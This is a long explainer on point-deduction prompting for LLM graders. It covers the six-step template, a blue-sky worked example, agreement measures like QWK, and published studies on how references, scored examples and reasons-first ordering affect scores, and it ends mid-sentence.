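# Point-deduction prompting for LLM graders: listing strengths, weaknesses and penalties before scoring

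## How the prompt works, and how agreement with human raters is measured

Point-deduction prompting is a way of getting a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to grade a piece of text. A plain grading prompt, the written instruction given to the model, asks only for a score. A point-deduction prompt requires the model, before giving a score, to write down what the user asked for, what the reference examples look like, what is good and bad about the answer, and how many points to deduct for each fault.

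An LLM grader is a language model that grades answers; researchers also call it a judge, an autorater or an autograder. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the wider practice as using LLMs to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Some set-ups ask the model which of two answers is better, but a point-deduction prompt asks it to score a single answer, which researchers call pointwise scoring. Comparing pairs seems easier, since Gu and colleagues cite work in which LLMs matched people more closely on pairs than on scores. But a teacher who has to give a mark out of 10 cannot use a ranking, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of LLMs grading mathematics solutions, lists rubric-based grading and feedback to students among the uses that need pointwise scores.

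### What goes into the prompt

Besides the user's request and the answer, the grader usually gets a rubric, which lists the criteria and score levels it must apply. Holistic scoring gives the whole answer one score, while analytic scoring gives a separate score for each criterion, such as accuracy or clarity. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe open-source grading software that scores analytically and sends each criterion to the model in a separate call. They separate the criteria because, in their view, a model that judges them all at once tends to mix them up, so that a fluent style can raise the accuracy score.

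A point-deduction prompt produces one overall score, as holistic scoring does, but it breaks that score down by fault, whereas analytic scoring breaks it down by criterion. The difference matters because a single fault can violate several criteria. For example, a false sentence in an explanation for children is inaccurate, unhelpful and unsuited to its audience.

The grader may also get a reference answer, which is a model solution to compare the answer with, or scored examples, which are sample answers with the scores people gave them. The reference answer shows what a good answer contains, but only the scored examples show how strict the human markers were.

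Gu and colleagues list 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 as common scoring scales. The choice of scale affects how closely LLM scores match human scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the match was closest on a scale of 0 to 5. The template below uses 10 points because subtraction from 10 is easy to follow.

### The six steps

> You will grade one answer out of 10. You have the user's request, the rubric, the reference examples and the answer.
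>
> 1. State what the user asked for, including any limits on length, form or audience.
> 2. Summarise the reference examples. If they carry scores, say why the weaker ones lost points.
> 3. List the answer's strengths.
> 4. List its weaknesses. Quote the words that show each one.
> 5. Merge any weaknesses that are the same fault. Give each distinct fault one deduction.
> 6. Start from 10, subtract the deductions and report the result.

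Step 1 turns the request into requirements that the grader can check, such as a word limit. Step 2 defines what a good answer contains and how strictly to mark it. Step 3 lists strengths so that the grader does not read only for faults. Step 4 requires quoted evidence, which makes invented faults easier to catch because anyone can look for the quoted words in the answer. Step 5 assigns a deduction to each fault and is meant to stop the grader from deducting points for the same fault twice. Step 6 bases the score on the listed deductions, so that a reader can redo the sum.

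Published experiments mostly test one step of the method at a time, or a closely related method. Parts of the prompt have precedents. The grader prompt in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), written for a Polish legal exam, asks for a score on each criterion and a bulleted list of deficiencies to justify it, but does not attach points to each deficiency. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives its grader a model solution and explicitly instructs it not to penalize the same error twice. Other prompts have almost no structure and only provide the mark scheme and ask for a whole-number score.

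### A worked example

A user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old in under 120 words. The correct explanation, Rayleigh scattering, is that air scatters the blue part of sunlight much more than the red part, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky.

The answer gets most of this right in a friendly tone, but it is 150 words long and uses "Rayleigh scattering" twice without explaining it. It ends by telling the child that the sky reflects the ocean, a common misconception. Suppose the prompt also contains a 90-word reference answer in everyday language, and a scored example whose only fault is one unexplained technical term, which people rated 9 out of 10.

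For step 1 the grader writes that the user wants the cause of the sky's colour, in under 120 words, at a level that a ten-year-old can follow. For step 2 it notes that the reference answer is short and free of jargon, and that people took one point off for an unexplained term. The strengths are the correct account of scattered blue light and the friendly tone. The weaknesses from step 4 turn into this deduction list, the written list of faults with evidence and points:

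| Fault | Evidence | Points off |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about the cause | The closing statement that the sky reflects the ocean | 3 |
| Too long | 150 words, where the user asked for under 120 | 1 |
| Technical term left unexplained | "Rayleigh scattering", used twice | 1 |

The sum is 10 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 5, so the answer scores 5 out of 10.

The grader deducts one point for the unexplained term, although it appears twice. Explaining the term at its first appearance would have fixed both places, so it is one fault, and a second deduction would be double penalisation. The scored example supports the one-point deduction for jargon, but the 3-point deduction for the false claim is a judgement. Some schemes replace such judgements with severity weights, which are fixed deductions for minor, major and critical faults.

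The arithmetic doesn't show that 5 is the right score. A person scoring the same answer might forgive the extra thirty words and give it a 6, or might think that a false explanation ruins the answer and give it a 3. Researchers test the grader by having people score a set of answers, running the grader on the same set, and comparing the two sets of scores.

### Five measures of agreement

Agreement means how closely the grader's scores match those of human raters, by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the usual ones can give very different results. Below, $g_i$ is the grader's score for answer $i$, $h_i$ is the human score, and $N$ is the number of answers.

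Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line. The value can be 1 even if the LLM's scores are well below the human scores.

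Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It measures only how closely the grader's ordering of the answers matches the human raters' ordering.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is stricter. It compares the disagreements that occurred with those that chance would produce if the two raters kept their habits but scored without regard to each other. The formula that Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, give for it can be rearranged into a ratio of two averages:

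$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_j (g_i - h_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared gap between the grader's score and the human's score for the same answer. The denominator is the average squared gap expected by chance, calculated by pairing every grader score with every human score, regardless of answer. Because the gaps are squared, a miss of three points counts nine times as much as a miss of one. QWK is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It is the most common measure in the studies covered by *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), people who run automated scoring in real exams generally accept values above 0.70 and consider values above 0.80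 strong.

The last two measures are simple averages. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, whichever way it goes. Signed error is the grader's score minus the human score, and its average shows harshness (below zero) or leniency (above zero):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |g_i - h_i|, \qquad \text{signed error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)$$

Many papers also report exact agreement, the share of answers on which the two scores are identical, and adjacent agreement, the share on which they differ by at most one point. Adjacent agreement can be high even for a poor grader if most human scores are close together. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models on American school essays scored from 1 to 6. Exact agreement was between 0.36 and 0.49, and adjacent agreement was between 0.82 and 0.95. But 85% of the essays had human scores of 2, 3 or 4, so a grader that always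 answered 3 would have had an adjacent agreement of 0.85.

### Why one number is not enough

Take five answers that people scored 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and three imaginary graders.

| Grader | Its five scores | Pearson | Rank | QWK | Mean absolute error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Bunched | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
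| Reversed | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.96 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The harsh grader has a perfect correlation with the human scores, but every one of its scores is two points too low. A paper that reported only the correlation would hide this error. QWK accounts for it. The average squared miss is 4, and pairing the human and grader scores at random gives an average squared gap of 9.92, so QWK is 1 − 4/9.92, or 0.60. This grader is also the easiest to repair, since adding two points to every score makes it match the human scores exactly.

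The bunched grader looks unbiased, with a signed error of exactly zero and the smallest absolute error of the three. Yet it gives the same 7 to answers that people scored 6 and 9, and adding a constant to its scores cannot separate them. Real graders also bunch their scores. In the essay study, the model Kimi-K2.6 had an average signed error of −0.01 but a QWK of only 0.493. Across all the models that Rangel and Davalos tested at full scale, 97% of scores were 2, 3 or 4, and essays that people had given a 6 got 4.00 on average. The prompt in that study contained a rubric and asked for a score with a short rationale, but it had no deduction list, so the study does not show whether itemising faults would spread the scores out.

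The reversed grader follows an example from Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), who point out in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* that a marker can reproduce the average and spread of the human marks exactly while ranking the work in reverse order. Their essay data show a milder version of this problem. Five LLMs marked short physics essays out of 100, with mean absolute errors between 9.6 and 25.1 marks when the prompt had no marking guide or scored examples. Adding both reduced the errors to between 3.0 and 5.9, but rank agreement with the human marks stayed near zero. The scored examples had moved the marks to where human marks usually fall, without making the models better at telling a better essay from a worse one. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 between pairs of them,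 so there was little agreed order for the models to match.

A useful minimum is one measure of order, one of level, and the signed error, which shows whether the grader scores too high or too low. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) roughly follows this rule, counting a grader as well aligned only if its QWK is near 1 and its average signed error is near 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, likewise advises reading correlation and agreement separately. These measures would still miss some bunching, which is easiest to see by comparing the grader's average score at each human score level.

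### Human raters as the yardstick

Nobody can look up an essay's true score, so the best available check on a grader is to compare its scores with those of trained examiners, who differ among themselves. If two examiners marking the same essays reach a QWK of 0.65 with each other, a grader that reaches 0.65 with either of them is doing about as well as a second examiner would. It makes little sense to reject that grader for falling short of 0.90. A grader's QWK is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured the QWK between examiners on the same essays.

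The largest recent case comes from British school exams. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 student answers to mock papers for the GCSE, the national exam at age 16. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently. Their QWK with each other was 0.65 in English, 0.84 in maths and 0.69 in the sciences. Fox and colleagues scored each model by averaging its QWK with one examiner and its QWK with the other. The best models reached 0.75 in English, 0.86 in maths and 0.74 in the sciences, slightly above the QWK between the examiners in each subject.

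The results call for some caution because Medly AI, the company where all three work, supplied the mock exams, and the English result rests on eight questions. Choosing the best model in each subject after seeing the results also makes the models look slightly better than they are. The study is still good evidence that a plain prompt with a proper mark scheme can match a second examiner. The prompt asked only for a mark, so the study doesn't test deduction lists, but it gives them a strong baseline to beat.

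A grader can agree with human examiners more than they agree with each other. If each examiner's mark is a shared standard plus some individual error, a comparison between two examiners includes both their errors. A grader that stays close to the shared standard adds very little error, so comparing it with either examiner includes not much more than that examiner's error. Agreement between humans is therefore a benchmark rather than a ceiling, though it is often mistaken for one. *BLUEX v2* (2026) calls it the practical ceiling when reporting a grader on Brazilian university entrance questions. That grader did stay below it, with a kappa of 0.69 against one reviewer and 0.64 against the other, while the two reviewers reached 0.820 with each other.

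The grader and the human raters should also be compared against the same kind of target, but often they aren't. Researchers commonly measure the grader's agreement with the average or median of several raters, then compare that figure with the agreement between single raters. Averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings, so the grader gets a cleaner target than any human did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using nine students' ratings of the readability of 124 pieces of computer code. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. The LLM grader scored 0.28 against the students' median, while the students scored 0.23 against each other, so the grader seemed to do better. The researchers then compared each student with the median of the other eight,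 the same kind of comparison the grader had, and the students scored 0.40. This removed the grader's apparent lead, although the new gap is not statistically significant with so few items.

A rough version of this correction needs only the published figures. If every pair of raters correlates at $r$ and all have the same spread, one rater should correlate with the average of $k$ others at about

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\; r}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

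*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to score images, messages and humorous acronyms, and reported that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.301 against 0.298). But the 0.301 measures agreement with the average of three raters. The formula puts one person's agreement with the average of the other two at about 0.37, so the LLM did somewhat worse than a person. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), agreement was 0.158 between pairs of human experts and 0.715 between the LLM and the average of 16 experts. One expert's agreement with the average of the other 15 should be about 0.34. The LLM still leads on that comparison, by about two thirds as much as the raw figures suggest.

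Two checks are sometimes used in place of human scores, but neither is an adequate substitute. One is to run the grader several times and see whether its scores stay the same. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small and by now old models gave the identical score three times running for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers. Their correlations with human scores were 0.275 and 0.340, although the nine human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly. The other check is to compare several different models. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), models from three companies labelled the mistakes that pupils made in maths tutoring. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the agreed human labels only at 0.524 to 0.597. The study tested labels rather than scores, but models that share a habit will agree on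 scores just as readily.

A grader can agree with human raters for the wrong reasons. Rangel and Davalos built a scorer that used only essay length, with cut-off points set from 100 human-scored essays, and it reached a QWK of 0.688. The best open-weight model, which read the essays with a rubric but had no such fitting, reached 0.604. Longer essays in that collection tend to be better, so length predicts the human scores fairly well, but it would be a poor reason to give a pupil for a grade.

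The human benchmark can also be less consistent on some answers than on others. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam to three trained examiners and a panel of LLMs. The examiners reached an alpha of only 0.36, while three leading LLMs reached 0.77. On ten of the answers, both groups reached 0.75. The whole gap came from the other five, all answers to a single question. The official marking regulation has no rule for answers that, like these, reach the right conclusion but leave out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLMs in the full panel, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none scored as strictly as the third examiner.

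All three examiners in that exam could see the same fault. In terms of deductions, two took off 2 to 4 points for it and the third took off 8 or 9. The grader sets the size of this deduction in step 5 of the template.

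## Reading the user's request and the reference examples first

Before the grader can decide how many points to deduct for a fault, it has to determine what counts as one. That depends on what the user wanted and what a good answer looks like, which the grader works out in steps 1 and 2.

In step 1 the grader restates the request. Otherwise, it might take a point off the blue-sky explanation for having no diagram or citing no source, although the user wanted neither. Once the grader has written down the requirements, it has to connect each deduction to one of them.

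Besides the explicit demands, the list in step 1 should include what any user would expect, such as accuracy. The user never asked for the explanation to be true, but the false claim about the ocean is the answer's worst fault. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), a study of biases in LLM graders, describes how graders that work from explicit criteria tend to overlook qualities the criteria leave out.

In step 2 the grader summarises the reference examples, which give it different information from the request and from each other:

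| Input | What the grader learns from it | In the blue-sky example |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist drawn from the request | What the answer must do | Explain the cause, in under 120 words, for a ten-year-old |
| Reference answer | What a good answer contains | Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light arrives from all over the sky |
| Scored example | How strictly people mark | One unexplained technical term, 9 out of 10 |

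A grader that had only the 90-word reference answer couldn't know whether the user had set a word limit or the writer happened to be brief.

### Checklists drawn from the request

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of such checklists. It contains 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, turned each request into a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, and people reviewed the checklists. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. The checklist covers each of these demands and includes a question about clear and logical structure, which the user never mentioned.

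GPT-4-Turbo then graded the answers. It received the checklist, wrote down each answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gave a score from 1 to 10. The prompt was therefore similar to the template, but it had no reference examples or deductions. The scores' correlation with human preferences was 0.925 with the checklists and 0.905 without them.

That is a small gain, and it concerns whole models, not single answers. Lin and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all the requests and compared the averages with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Averaging over a thousand requests cancels out many errors on individual answers, so a grader can rank chatbots well and still misjudge many single answers.

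The main comparison covered only 14 models, so the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.905 runs from about 0.72 to 0.97. The difference between the two correlations is less uncertain than that because both come from the same answers, but a difference of 0.02 could still be chance. The paper's main results give 0.940 for the checklist-based score, so this correlation varies between two analyses in the same paper by almost as much as the checklists changed it.

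The template also differs from that experiment in that the grader writes its own checklist, and nobody reviews it before the grader uses it. If the grader misreads the request in step 1, the mistake carries through to the score.

### Turning a reference answer into a mark scheme

The evidence for analysing reference answers is stronger and comes from mathematics competitions. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs, where incomplete attempts can earn partial credit. They had 90 human-graded proofs, scored from 1 to 4, of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also collected 385 proofs from the 2025 international and US olympiads, which human judges had scored from 0 to 7, and removed most of the proofs that scored zero because there were so many.

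In the one-step version, the grader saw only the problem and the proof, looked for errors and gave a score. The full version had five steps:

1. Sort the published solutions to the problem into groups of similar ones.
2. Find the group that most resembles the proof.
3. Break that reference solution down into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Distribute seven points among them, which produces a rubric for this problem.
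5. Look for errors in the proof and score it with the rubric.

An intermediate version gave the grader the matching reference solution but left out the analysis and the rubric.

| Version | QWK, 2025 olympiads | QWK, shortlisted problems |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no reference | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference added | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Reference analysed, rubric derived | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On the 2025 olympiads, including a reference raised QWK by only 0.06, while analysing it and deriving a rubric added another 0.25. The average error fell from 2.32 points to 2.27 with the reference, and to 1.49 with the rubric. The one-step grader could recognise a complete proof, but it almost never gave an incomplete one less than 3 out of 7. With the rubric, it could check which necessary ideas were present. Giving more points to ideas that are harder to find raised QWK slightly, to 0.72 on both sets.

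The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since Mahdavi and colleagues saw no consistent improvement from averaging scores over several runs of the one-step grader. They also point out that the analysis and the rubric don't depend on the proof, so a model can produce them once per problem and reuse them. The same is true of the summary in step 2. Writing it once lets a person check it and holds every answer to the same standard.

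The experiment still differs from the template because its rubric awards points for progress instead of deducting them for faults. The researchers also tested the analysis and the rubric only together, so a short summary without a rubric might help much less.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, applied a similar idea to long prose answers, such as meeting summaries and answers to questions about contracts. A model splits the reference answer into scoring points and gives each a weight $w_i$ of 3 if it is critical, 2 if it is moderately important and 1 if it is minor. The grader then decides how well the answer covers each point, with $m_i$ equal to 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none:

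$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A separate conflict penalty uses the same formula but replaces $m_i$ with 1 for each point the answer contradicts and with 0 for the rest.

Suppose the blue-sky reference yields three scoring points: air scatters blue light more than red (weight 3), the scattered light arrives from all over the sky (weight 2), and sunlight is a mixture of colours (weight 1). An answer that covers only the first two gets a coverage score of 5/6, or 0.83. If it also claims that the sky reflects the ocean, it contradicts the critical point, so its conflict penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. The extra thirty words change neither number, because the word limit is in the request, not the reference.

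On all ten tasks, the coverage score followed the ranking of the answers more closely than a checklist drawn from the question alone, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.23 for the checklist. However, GPT-4o produced the ranking, so the result shows agreement with another model's judgement rather than with people's. The tasks also favour the reference answer, since a question about a contract reveals little about what the contract contains. A checklist should do better on a request like the G20 essay, which spells out most of what the user wants.

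People can also do the extraction. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning in Greek, legal experts marked the passages in each reference answer that a correct answer has to cover.

### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

A reference answer usually shows one good way to respond. A grader that treats every difference from it as a fault will penalise correct answers that use a different approach. *Curse of Knowledge* calls this solution fixation bias.

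A grader that relies on reference answers can be too strict far more often than too lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader judged 624 short answers right or wrong by comparing them with references. It was too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the references were incomplete. The researchers also looked at 26 answers that had been labeled wrong based on references but that human annotators found factually correct. Graders given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while graders given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

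A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. In step 4, the grader should have to state what is wrong with a claim that differs from the reference, not list the difference itself as a weakness.

*LEXam* (2025) is a benchmark built from 340 Swiss university law exams. Two legally trained researchers tuned its grading prompt to check how closely an answer follows the legal structure of the professor's model answer and to penalise errors such as invented statute citations. They found the penalties difficult to calibrate. A student may reach a defensible conclusion through an argument the professor didn't use, and a grader that checks for adherence to the model answer may deduct points for it.

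The LEXam grader still did well overall. It combined three models by taking the lowest of their scores. The researchers compared the grader with each of three experts in turn, checking whose score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The grader was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. Taking the lowest score improved the results, so the single models were probably too lenient overall, and excessive penalties can't have been the main problem. But a test on 50 answers could easily miss unfair deductions for the occasional unusual argument.

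A wrong reference does more damage. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their graders deliberately false solutions to school and textbook physics questions, some correct answers received almost no marks, and the average error rose from 4–12% of the available marks to 29–60%. The ranking of the answers was less affected. On the school questions, Gemini's rank correlation fell only from 0.845 to 0.744.

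Graders can also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers to factual questions with incorrect ones. Graders often disregarded the replacement and relied on what they had learned in training, even with common changes to the prompt. This is a problem when the reference is right and the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date, though it seems sensible when the reference is false.

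These two results may be compatible, because a model can recall a simple fact and notice that the reference contradicts it, but it would have to solve a physics problem to find the error in a worked solution. Either way, the written summary from step 2 helps a person check the grader, because it shows whether the grader took its standard from the reference or from memory. Letting the grader write its own reference answer doesn't avoid the problem, since a grader that is confident in a wrong answer will penalise correct ones (*Do Before You Judge*, 2025).

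The proof-grading prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) warns that the reference may not be the only valid solution. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) also tells the grader to treat the marking scheme as advisory and to accept a different order, different intermediate results or another technique. When there are several reference solutions, matching the answer to the most similar one, as Mahdavi and colleagues did, makes an unfair comparison less likely.

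### Scored examples can pull the score

Scored examples can also distort the grader's scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a grader of financial advice whose scores for unrelated answers shifted after they added one example of a 4-point answer. This observation prompted their study, but they give no figures for it. They measured the closely related effect of a reference answer with a score attached.

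Five models scored 4,781 answers from two datasets on a scale of 1 to 5, once without a reference and once with a reference labelled as a 5. Adding the reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46%, roughly twice as many as reversing the order of the rubric's levels did.

Adding a reference often improved agreement with human scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with those scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.55 to 0.63 on the other, although the higher figures also involve a majority vote over three runs. References labelled 1 to 4 were less helpful, and three of the models tended to give scores close to the label. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only a full-mark reference.

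A full-mark reference can't show how many points a weaker answer should lose. The blue-sky prompt has a single scored example, at 9 out of 10, which could bias other scores towards 9. Showing one example at every score level might offset this bias, but Li and colleagues tested only one reference at a time.

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* uses an example at every score level. The researchers had an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, score 500 school essays from each of three grades on a scale of 0 to 4. Their plain prompt with examples shows five essays, each followed only by its score. Their redesigned prompt shows the same five essays but follows each with the evidence in the essay, the reason that evidence earns the score, and then the score.

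The redesigned prompt also tells the grader not to score an essay by its resemblance to the samples. An essay can earn a 3 with a different mix of features from the sample essay that scored a 3, so the grader has to apply the rubric. The grader must also base its analysis on the new essay, not on the wording of the sample analyses.

The QWK with human scores was as follows:

| School grade | Plain, no examples | Plain, examples with scores | Redesigned, no examples | Redesigned, examples with analyses |
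|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.626 | 0.700 | 0.679 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 0.635 | 0.691 | 0.727 | 0.845 |
| 8 | 0.639 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.886 |

Adding examples to the plain prompt raised QWK by 0.06 to 0.07, while adding examples with analyses to the redesigned prompt raised it by 0.12 to 0.18. The analyses probably account for some of the difference, but the redesigned prompt also defines the skill, the task and the evidence in far more detail, which may have helped the model use the examples better. The researchers also did not separately test the warning against matching. Even the best result was below the QWK of 0.94 to 0.96 between the two human raters.

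None of these experiments separates the effect of summarising examples from the effect of including them. The essay prompt supplies finished analyses, so the grader doesn't have to write one. The proof-grading experiment adds a rubric along with the analysis. A direct test would compare two prompts with the same examples, only one of which requires the grader to summarise them before reading the answer.

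## Writing strengths and weaknesses before the score

After summarising the request and the examples, the grader lists the answer's strengths and weaknesses (steps 3 and 4). Both lists come before the score so that the score can depend on them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. If it gave the score first, the score couldn't depend on the lists, and the model might then write them to justify it.

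Suppose the grader gives the blue-sky explanation an 8 first, because of its friendly tone. When it later addresses the false claim about the ocean, it can call the claim minor or contradict the score, but it can't change the 8.

Putting the lists first only makes it possible for them to influence the score. A grader can still name a serious error and give a high score.

### Why the template asks for strengths

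Step 6 only subtracts, so strengths don't add points, but listing them can still change the size of the deductions. A grader that has written that the account of scattered light is correct may treat the ocean claim as an error at the end of a mostly sound explanation, and take off 3 points instead of 8. A grader asked only for faults doesn't write down what the answer got right, so it may be harsher.

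*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of one-sided judgements. In the first, two standard prompts led graders to dwell on typos in a news summary, overlook how well it read and invent some details. In the second, the grader judged how well a story conveyed emotion. Some plot points worked well and others were too idealised to be moving, but with each standard prompt the grader missed one of these. The researchers' own prompt produced judgements that covered both sides. They chose these cases to illustrate their method, and the prompts differed in several ways, so the cases don't show that asking for strengths improves scores in general.

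### Early tests of the order

An early test gave a discouraging result. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, had ChatGPT score short machine-written stories from 0 to 100. The test used 200 story openings, each with five continuations that people had rated. One prompt asked only for a score, and another asked for reasons before the score.

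| Prompt | How ChatGPT chose its words | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Most likely token each time | 0.499 | 0.517 |
| Score only | Random sampling | 0.476 | 0.490 |
| Reasons, then score | Random sampling, average of five runs | 0.472 | 0.508 |

The researchers compared the top and bottom rows and concluded that giving reasons first slightly lowered performance. But those rows also differ in how ChatGPT sampled its words. Compared with the middle row, reasons-first is 0.004 lower on one measure and 0.018 higher on the other, so most of the apparent loss may come from the difference in sampling.

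They attribute the result to ChatGPT's reasons, which were mostly negative and much the same from story to story. The scores followed these reasons more than the stories, so they were lower and closer together. In a separate test where ChatGPT had to pick the better of two stories, asking for reasons first also led to more ties, often because it found both stories equally poor. A list of generic complaints can therefore make a grader's scores bunch together. The template's requirement for quoted evidence should help, since a quotation has to come from the answer being graded, but this study did not test that.

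Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, directly tested the effect of this order. They collected 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or contradiction. Four versions of GPT rated the severity of each set's problems from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each set. The table shows the average ratings for three of the models with one wording of the instructions.

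| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The older GPT-4 gave similar reasons in both orders but scored two points more harshly when the reasons came first, as one would expect if reasons influence a score only when they precede it. The order hardly changed the newer GPT-4's scores. The score from the fourth model, a later GPT-3.5, went from 5.49 to 7.66 with a different wording.

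That model did become harsher when it was prompted to give reasons after the score, though these reasons came too late to influence it. The likely cause is the instruction to point out the issues, which was in the prompt before the model wrote anything. An instruction to find faults can therefore change the score even when the model doesn't list them first.

The prompt also contained special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules and retested one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order of reasons and score made less difference. Writing reasons first may therefore affect scores partly by getting the model to apply its instructions. However, the study had no human ratings, so it shows that the order changes the score but not that reasons-first scores are more accurate.

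### Explanation as one setting among eight

By 2025, researchers were treating the explanation as one of many settings to tune. Wen and colleagues identified eight settings, including the scoring scale, the number of scored examples and the order of the prompt's parts. The prompt could ask for no explanation, a short one before the score, or one after it. The eight settings allow 12,960 combinations, too many to test one by one.

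Their method starts from a common prompt and changes one setting at a time to estimate which options help. It then keeps the five best prompts, alters them, tests the new versions against human scores and repeats. The researchers ran it with two fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, on summaries, dialogue replies, stories and sentences that describe data.

They calculated each option's advantage, which is how much higher its rank correlation with human scores was than the average across options for the same setting. The figures below are multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation across datasets and criteria in brackets.

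| Explanation | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.54 (2.00) | +0.32 (1.48) |
| Before the score | −0.56 (2.03) | −0.02 (1.74) |
| After the score | +0.02 (1.65) | −0.30 (1.28) |

Leaving out the explanation worked best on average for both models, but it beat explaining first by only about 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.003 for Qwen. The standard deviations are larger than these gaps, so the best choice varied with the task and the criterion. In a preliminary test on dialogue replies, adding an explanation made a negligible difference to GPT-4o-mini. Other settings mattered far more. Having GPT-4o-mini write its own reference answer while scoring was about 0.22 worse than using no reference.

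The search tested short, free-form explanations, not separate lists of strengths and weaknesses with quotations. Its results are still a reason not to expect much from the order alone. The graders also produced only one judgement per answer, always choosing the most likely token, which may put written explanations at a disadvantage.

### Written reasons narrow the spread of scores

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each score on the scale. Normally the user sees only one score, usually the most likely one. If the software gives access to the probabilities, it's possible to calculate a mean over all the scores instead:

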